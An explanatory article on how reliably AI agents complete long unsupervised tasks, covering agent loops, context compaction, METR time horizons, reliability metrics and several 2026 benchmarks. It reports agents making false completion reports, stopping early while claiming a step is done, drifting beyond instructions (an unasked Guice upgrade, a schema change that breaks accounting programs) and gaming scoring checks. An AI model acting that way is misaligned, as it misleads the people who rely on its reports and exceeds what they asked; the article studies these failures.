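# Reliability of AI agents on long unsupervised work: unfinished tasks, drift and the burden of oversight

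## What a long unsupervised run is and how it can fall short

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again, until it stops or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers messages, an agent edits files, runs programs, searches the web and fills in forms. People now give agents assignments that last hours or days, such as moving a large piece of software to a newer technology, and do something else in the meantime. They often come back to find that they have to finish the work, correct it or explain the task again.

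Researchers have only recently begun to study how reliably agents finish long unsupervised tasks and how much human effort that takes. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, partly because software is comparatively easy to check by running the program and its tests.

### How an agent works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model itself only produces text. A tool is an action that other software performs at the model's request, such as reading a file or running a command. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, calls the software around the model the harness. The harness supplies the tools and manages what the model sees. To read a file, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness opens the file and adds its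 contents to the text that the model reads next.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one short run from start to finish. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file.

1. The model asks to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: three failures.
2. The model asks for auth.ts and for the file that holds its tests. The harness returns both.
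3. The model edits auth.ts and asks to run the tests again. All three pass.
4. The model writes one sentence, saying that it has fixed the bug and the tests pass, and requests no tool. The harness treats the missing request as the end of the run and hands the sentence to the developer.

Nothing in the loop checks that last sentence. A test run one step earlier supports it, but the loop would have ended the same way if the model had written it straight after step 2. Somebody has to provide a verifier, which is a test, program or person that decides whether work meets its requirements. Without one, as Anthropic puts it in its glossary for Claude Code, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". The harness also sets no limit on rounds or spending unless the developer asks for one. A cap of two rounds of tool use would have stopped this run before the edit.

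The model also has no memory of its own between steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the harness for OpenAI's coding agent therefore sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, including all tool requests and results, so the text gets longer as the work goes on. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take into account at once, and the model's own output counts towards it. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window before it has finished.

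Harnesses respond with compaction, replacing the accumulated text with a shorter version, usually a summary. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary, which is meant to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and leave out redundant output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. But the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the later steps will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes these choices as irreversible, because once text has left the window, the agent can recover it only if the harness has stored it elsewhere.

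A session is one continuous run of an agent. A new session begins with a context window that contains only what the harness loads at the start, such as a file of standing instructions for the project. The harness may keep a complete log of the old session on disk, but the log helps only when something loads the relevant part into the model's window. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

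### Three kinds of length

People call a run "long" for different reasons, and the reasons come apart.

One measure of a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. The research organisation METR uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR says explicitly that the figure measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run on its own. METR times skilled people who are new to the material, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and would probably take less time for someone who already knows the code.

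The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

An agent's clock time can differ from the time a person would need for the same task. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A task that takes a person a working day may therefore take an agent an hour or two. But a slow set of tests lengthens a run without making the task harder, and Osmani describes agents that pause for hours until a person approves the next action. An agent that watches a stream of incoming messages for a month and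 deals with each one separately has a very long run without doing any long task.

A run's length can also be measured in steps, meaning rounds of the loop. Each step takes up space in the context window and is another opportunity for a mistake. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes long-horizon work as reasoning, tool use and revision over many interdependent steps, sometimes across several context windows or sessions. The interdependence matters because a mistake in step 30 does most harm when step 300 builds on it. Published step counts need careful reading because developers use the word "turn" in two ways. In Anthropic's walkthrough, a turn is one round of the loop, so the run on auth.ts takes four turns. Bolin defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply, which makes the same run one turn.

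### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently because the model's output varies between runs. An agent can therefore be capable of a task, meaning that it can succeed, without being reliable, which in the simplest sense means succeeding each time.

Three measures keep the two apart. The first, pass@1, is the average share of attempts that succeed. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, added pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent of each other, then

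$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds (pass@4) is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%. The chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect the agent to work every time. For unsupervised work, pass@k also assumes a good verifier, because a person or program has to pick out the attempt that succeeded.

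The true success rate $p$ is unknown in practice, so Yao and colleagues run a task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and compute $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power gives 41%, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

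The 41% also depends on every task being equally hard for the agent. If the agent always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20, its pass@1 is still 80%, but its pass^4 is 80% too. An average of 80% can therefore go with a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. Attempts can also fail together for reasons outside the agent, such as a test machine with too little memory, so they are not always independent.

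Researchers use "reliability" in different senses. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary software through its screen, equates it with success on every repeated run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader notion taken from fields like aviation and nuclear power. It covers consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, in the narrow sense of limited damage when something goes wrong.

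They want all of this to be independent of raw ability. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task, for example, is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 1 again for one that always fails. That is a sensible way to measure consistency, but anyone who wants the work done will care first about repeated success, and about the other properties mainly for the runs that fail.

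All these measures treat an attempt as a success or a failure. Partial credit records how much of a task the agent got right, and benchmarks increasingly report both figures, as Ma and colleagues do for a set of desktop tasks. The two figures can differ widely. If a hundred runs each complete nine parts out of ten, the average partial credit is 90% but the rate of full completion is zero. If ninety runs complete everything and ten achieve nothing, both figures are 90%.

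### One migration, five outcomes

Suppose a company has a web application built on an outdated framework, and a developer asks an agent to move it to a current one. The application has ten parts, such as login, search and payments. It should behave as it did before, and the job should take two days. The one rule is that the agent must not change the database schema (the layout of tables and columns in which the application stores its data), because the accounting department's programs read the same tables. The developer types all this into the first message on Monday morning and expects a working application by Tuesday evening.

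On Tuesday evening nine of the ten parts work, and the agent correctly reports in its final message that payments does not. This is partial completion. The agent may have lacked a password for the payment provider, or it may have just stopped. Either way, the developer knows which part remains but not necessarily how much work it needs. Calling the job "90% done" assumes that the ten parts are equal, and payments may be the hardest.

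Now suppose the same nine parts work but the agent reports that all ten do. A grader that counts working parts still gives the run 90%, since the code is identical, but the agent has made a false completion report. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The term applies whether or not the agent meant to mislead, as it may have run the wrong test or misread the output. The consequences for the developer are worse than in the first case, because they may switch off the old application and hear about the payments problem from customers. After that, they will also have to check the reports that are true.

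In a third version, all ten parts work but the accounting programs crash. During Monday night the conversation outgrew the context window, and the harness compacted it into a summary. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, such a summary keeps the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. This one lost the rule about the schema, and on Tuesday the agent added a column to the customer table because that made part seven simpler. This is context loss, in which the agent loses information it still needs. The term also covers information that is still in the window but that the model has stopped using. If the developer had put the rule in the project's standing instruction file, which Claude Code rereads after compaction, the model would have had it in context on Tuesday. Even without that, a test comparing the schema before and after would have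 caught the change. If the agent called the migration finished, the run also included a false completion report, since that term describes what the agent reported rather than how the work went wrong.

Drift is harder to trace to a single moment. In part two the agent tidies a confusing form while moving it. In part five it redesigns three other forms to match the tidied one. By part nine it is leaving out an export function that looks obsolete. Each change is small and has a reason, but by Tuesday evening the company has ten working parts of a rather different application. Drift can happen even if the original instruction stays in the context window throughout. Context loss can also cause it, and Osmani describes a goal that loses some of its meaning with each successive summary.

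Finally, suppose the ten parts work, the schema is untouched, and the application behaves as before, but the developer stepped in six times along the way. A test of the finished application records a full success. It was not an unaided success, which requires a correct result with no human intervention after the first instruction. Having to repeat the schema rule for the third time may count more against the agent than asking a sensible question about the payment provider, which is part of ordinary delegation.

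The count is also a poor measure of the oversight burden, which is the human time and attention spent instructing, watching, checking and repairing. Typing six messages might take ten minutes, but the developer had to read the agent's work to find out that they were needed. At twenty minutes for each of the ten parts, the reading comes to more than three hours. The developer would spend the same three hours checking a flawless run, unless they had some other good reason to trust it.

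## How reliability falls as tasks get longer

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. The simplest way to put numbers on this is to suppose that a task consists of $n$ steps, that the agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent of each other, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The agent then succeeds only if all $n$ steps go right:

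$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

Agents also repair mistakes. In the short run on auth.ts, a bad edit would have shown up as a failing test, and the agent could have tried again. If an agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do any damage, its effective success rate per step rises to

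$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1-(1-p)(1-c).$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, the effective rate is 0.999, and the agent finishes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Catching nine errors out of ten therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors, if we ignore the extra steps that repairs take.

But $c$ depends on the kind of mistake. In the web application migration, tests of the ten parts would catch a broken login page but not a new column in the customer table that breaks only the accounting department's programs. On a long run with good tests, most of the errors that remain are ones that no test covers.

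### Success rates with a half-life

Steps are hard to compare between agents, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. In May 2025 Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, used METR's measure of length instead, the time a person would need. Ord proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute's worth of work. Success then falls with length in the way a radioactive sample decays:

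$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}.$$

This is the compounding rule with human minutes in place of steps. If an agent gets through each minute's worth of work with probability $p$, it gets through $t$ minutes with probability $p^t$, and $H$ is the length at which $p^t$ reaches one half. $H$ is therefore the agent's 50% time horizon. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $q$:

$$t_q = H\log_2(1/q).$$

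If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours, its 90% horizon about 2.4 hours, and its 99% horizon about 14 minutes. Someone who needs the work to be right 99 times out of 100 can therefore only hand over tasks about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon.

The half-life rule also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't be counted on to do two. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

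Ord found that the half-life rule fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curves did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The best model in that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. The match is worse for OpenAI's GPT-5. A forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* quotes METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the rule predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

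In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate, persuaded by an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a slightly more general formula, the Weibull curve, which one can write as

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/H)^k}.$$

This is the half-life rule when $k = 1$. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate is highest at the start and then falls. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and they hardly changed as models improved. For people attempting the same tasks, $k$ was about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

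### How METR estimates time horizons

According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically times about four human attempts at each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. It then runs the agent on each task, normally six times, and a program scores the results. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, where the agent has satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

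For each agent, METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. According to this formula, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds by $e^{-\beta}$. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, $H = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, so each doubling of length cuts its odds by a little over 40%.

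The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% point. The table compares three agents with the same 50% horizon, 16 hours, but different curves. The METR-type curve uses the slope implied by GPT-5's figures.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 25% |
| METR's logistic curve | 2.9 hours | 3.4 minutes | 36% |
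| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 35% |

Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two fits were even further apart at high success rates, and the Weibull curve's estimate of the 99% horizon was only a twentieth of the estimate from METR's curve. Ord leans towards the Weibull curve as more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. This uncertainty matters for unsupervised work, where users often need a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%.

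A time horizon is also a poor guide to performance on work unlike the tasks used to measure it. METR's original suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not show that an agent can replace an employee for a day.

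### Chance failures and predictable failures

METR reported that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If every run were an independent coin toss and METR ran each task six times, the agent would succeed every time on only one task in 64 and fail every time on one in 64. GPT-5's results were very different, so a good part of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Running the agent again could help only with the third of tasks that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. But someone who delegates the same sort of work every week can find out fairly quickly which tasks the agent always completes, and can trust it more on those than its average success rate suggests.

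Differences between tasks could also explain Hamilton's falling hazard rates. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62% on two-hour tasks and 52% on four-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the one-hour figure would give only 56% and 31% for the longer tasks. The average falls more and more slowly because almost all the successes at greater lengths come from the easy tasks, even though the hazard rate stays constant within each run. Ord had pointed out this effect in 2025. METR's data record whether an agent finished each task but not when it went wrong, so we cannot tell from them whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

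Nguyen and Fithian tested the link between length and difficulty more directly, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Outside that range, it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is hard to reconcile with any rule in which each additional minute carries the same risk, because a 30-minute task is fifteen times as long as a 2-minute one but was barely harder for these systems.

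They also call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong". Tasks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together, and so do repeated runs on one task. METR gives large families less weight for this reason. Correlated runs do not necessarily make the fitted success curve wrong, as Nguyen and Fithian note, but six runs on one task provide less information than runs on six unrelated tasks.

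### Time horizons in late 2026

Until November 2026, METR estimated time horizons using the suite of 228 tasks described in its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published that January. Thirty-one of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the other times. When METR switched to this suite from a smaller one, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

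METR's task suite soon had too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the model could already do nearly every task in the suite. With so few failures, the suite cannot locate the model's 50% point well. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

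The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

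METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, from 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are again estimates.

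The curves in the table give a rough idea of when agents might do long tasks dependably. Suppose the new pace continues and horizons at every success rate double every 3.6 months. A shared doubling time fits METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same speed. The 99% horizon would then reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months under the half-life rule, or about three years under the Weibull curve.

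The update also covers work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and had staff judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to support a trend.

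Training is one likely reason for the gap. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define or takes months to show. Quick feedback also helps an agent during a run, because a failing test lets it repair a mistake before building on it. Judgment-heavy work therefore probably has a lower $c$ as well as a lower $p$. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between its models' results on METR's original tasks and their results on work that its employees delegate.

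### Two controlled studies of length

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. Two 2026 studies varied length more deliberately, but both used weaker models than those in METR's latest results.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by estimated human time into four groups (up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 2 hours or more), with 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. Ten models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. All ten models have downloadable weights, and they range from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

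In the standard harness, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% as tasks got longer, and was 52.1% on the longest. All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but by very different amounts. MiniMax M2.5 went from 93.9% to 82.8%, while Mistral Nemo went from 53.5% to 8.1%. Results on short tasks did not fully predict results on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest with 66.7%.

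The field mattered at least as much as the length of the task. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. They attribute the difference to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes, much of it presumably reading, may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. In some fields, the time a person takes is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps, which limits how far a half-life measured on software tasks applies elsewhere.

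Khanal and colleagues also argue that reliability falls faster than the compounding rule predicts, because an agent that has made one error tends to persist in it. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours is equivalent to four short ones, the rule predicts that the model would succeed on $0.758^4$, or 33%, of tasks that long, and its actual success rate was 22.2%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted at that length, by varying margins. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 84.8% of these longer tasks against a prediction of 74%. The factor of four is a rough guess, so these results do not settle whether success falls faster or slower than the compounding rule predicts.

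The other evidence for persistent errors is that more runs failed before completing the first subtask as tasks got longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that failed this early rose from 1% to 25%. The increase might instead mean that long tasks are harder at the start.

The second harness let the agent keep notes and showed them to the model at every step. For each of the ten models, the notes either lowered partial-credit scores on long tasks or made no difference, perhaps because writing them used up steps. The harness also limited the number of steps and stopped any run whose accumulated input passed 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Such limits affect long tasks most, so some of the decline may be due to the limits rather than the models.

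These success rates are not estimates for the best current models. The strongest three of the ten models completed about 80% or more of even the longest tasks, and many of those tasks are far shorter than the week-long work in METR's update. The difference between fields is more likely to hold for current models, because it comes partly from the number of steps the tasks require.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, used four artificial tasks in which the number of dependent steps could be set exactly. In three of them, the model tracks account balances through transactions, follows a variable through reassignments, or applies edits to a short string. In the fourth, which is closest to ordinary agent work, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and can learn where each link leads only by inspecting it with a tool. A simulator that knows the right answer checks every run.

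The 10,664 runs came from nine models, six of them open (from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek V3) and three small and proprietary (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Mittal compared three shapes for the decline in success in each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the geometric curve $p^n$ fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply.

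The hidden chain produced the steepest declines. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but with sixteen the best result was 33%, and GPT-4o-mini fell to 7%. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. That last drop looks too steep for a constant failure rate per link, which would have squared the 87% to give 76% at sixteen links. All the reported rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen runs for each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the overall decline is too large to be due to chance.

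Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. In the ordinary version of the first three tasks, the model received one instruction per turn and saw the whole conversation. A second version kept the same number of turns but cut the visible history to a short window, with some information carried forward. A third gave all the instructions in one message. Shortening the history made performance worse, which suggests that long text was not the main problem. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third in the ordinary version and by half with the shortened history. With everything in one message, the odds also fell by about a third per doubling, but from a lower starting point.

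The number of dependent operations therefore hurt performance more in this experiment than the length of the text did. But the longest task had only 32 short operations, far too few to fill a modern context window, so text length may still matter in runs with hundreds of tool calls. Cutting the history to a short window is also a cruder method than the summaries coding agents use.

Within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a hazard rate that rises during a run, the opposite of what Ord inferred from METR's data. The two findings may not conflict, because Mittal looked inside individual runs, while Ord compared tasks of different lengths. Accuracy could also fall without the model getting worse, because in a chain of calculations, one wrong balance makes later balances wrong even if the model does every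 later sum correctly.

Mittal then projects success rates for real work from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, arriving at 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. These projections cannot be relied on because they do not follow from the geometric rule, which gives about 2% for 8 steps ($0.61^8$) and practically zero for 100 ($0.61^{100}$).

Several of Mittal's models date from 2024, and agents that finish a week's worth of human work cannot be collapsing within sixteen steps. Mittal's agents rarely recovered after a first error. This is probably the finding that applies least to the newest models, because agents that succeed on much longer tasks almost certainly make and repair errors along the way.

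## Why agents finish most of a task and leave the rest

An agent that is fairly good at every part of a job will most likely leave some of it unfinished. Suppose the job has eight parts, and the agent has an independent 80% chance of completing each one. On average it completes 80% of the parts, but it completes all eight in only $0.8^8$, or 17%, of runs. In 63% of runs, it leaves one or two parts unfinished.

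Small improvements in how reliably an agent completes each part of a job make it much more likely to finish the whole job. If the agent completed each part 90% of the time, it would finish the job 43% of the time. To finish the job 90% of the time, it would need to complete each part 98.7% of the time.

But the parts of a real job are rarely independent. One may build on another, and an agent that struggles with one may struggle with all of them. A November 2026 benchmark gives some idea of how much this dependence matters.

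### Nine models building on their own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps, with 574 steps in all. Each step is a complete request that a developer might give an agent, rather than one round of the agent's loop. In one task, the agent first writes an interpreter (a program that runs code) for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua. It then updates the interpreter to versions 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, one request at a time. In every task, each step after the first starts from the code the agent left behind, including any mistakes. The agent has two to four hours per step, or 10 to 60 hours per task.

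The Lua task is one of 20 version upgrades. In another 18 tasks, the agent adds features to a program, following the release history of a real project. In 18 more, it speeds up a software library without changing the output. In the remaining 13, it migrates an old application to newer technology, much like the web application in the earlier example.

After each step, a program tests the code, and the agent earns credit for the step only if the code passes every test. Most of these programs also recheck what earlier steps established. In the speed tasks, the code must also beat a reference solution. A run solves its task only if the agent earns credit for every step. Zeng and colleagues tried to cheat their own tests before using them and fixed the weaknesses they found. One trick, storing the answers to repeated inputs, made an encryption function look 194 times faster.

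Each model attempted each task four times.

| Model | Steps passed | Runs that solved the whole task | Tasks solved at least once in four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
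| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model in any run. The differences between models next to each other in the table are small compared with the uncertainty. Opus 5.5's score of 18.5%, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval from 11.6% to 25.7%. The models also ran in different harnesses, so the table compares combinations of model and harness.

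Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps. If the steps had been independent and equally hard, it would have completed an eight-step task about 1% of the time. Its actual completion rate was far higher, at 18.5%, and its successes were concentrated in certain runs. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

One likely reason is that mistakes carry over from earlier steps. Most of the test programs recheck earlier behaviour, so a single bug from step two can make the agent fail every later step until it fixes the bug. But some tasks are harder than others and some models are weaker, and either difference would make failures cluster even if no mistakes carried over. Researchers could separate these explanations by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous steps, which Zeng and colleagues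 plan to do but have not yet done.

The share of runs that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9% in the first fifth of a task to 9.0% in the last fifth. The share of steps passed fell much less, from 40.7% to 27.8%, so many runs passed late steps after failing earlier ones. In one task, the agent writes a tool that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and then updates it through 14 versions of the network's rules. Of the 36 runs by all nine models, 15 passed the first step, 3 passed the thirteenth and 6 passed the fourteenth, so at least three runs passed the last step without passing the thirteenth.

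Each step in the Ethereum task has between about 1,000 and 3,800 test cases, and a single wrong result fails the whole step. A failed step may therefore be very nearly finished. This rule is strict, but programs on a network like Ethereum have to agree with each other exactly.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Across all models, agents solved the task in 15.0% of runs when the job was to speed up a library, 13.9% for migrations, 5.1% for new features and 2.9% for version upgrades. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of its speed runs and 1.3% of its version upgrades. A version upgrade requires the agent to build a large system and then repeatedly change how it behaves without breaking anything else, whereas a faster library only has to do what it did before. In 88.2% of failed speed steps, nothing was missing and the output was correct, but the code was not fast enough compared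 with the reference solution.

### Stopping with time left

Agents rarely ran out of time in Multi-step SWE, where only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24–37% of the available time, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were the exceptions, running out of time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps. The three runs that solved the Ethereum task took 6.4 to 7.5 of the 28 hours allowed.

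An agent's run normally ends when the model stops requesting tools, so the models themselves ended these runs early. In about half of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete. In another 26%, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents gave the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3%.

When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the successful and failed sessions lasted about equally long. Zeng and colleagues found that the sessions differed mainly in what the agent compared its work with.

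One task was to write a CSS layout engine, a program that works out where each element of a web page goes. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote an engine that passed every test the model could see but got the size of floats wrong. Floats are elements, such as pictures, that text flows around, and 2 of the visible tests covered them, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. Writing more tests of its own might not have helped the model, because an agent that misreads a specification will usually repeat the mistake in its tests.

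In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against a standard that did not depend on their own understanding. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built an established set of conformance tests from material on the machine and fixed the bugs they exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon checked its code against only one existing TLS program. In a migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and reversed it.

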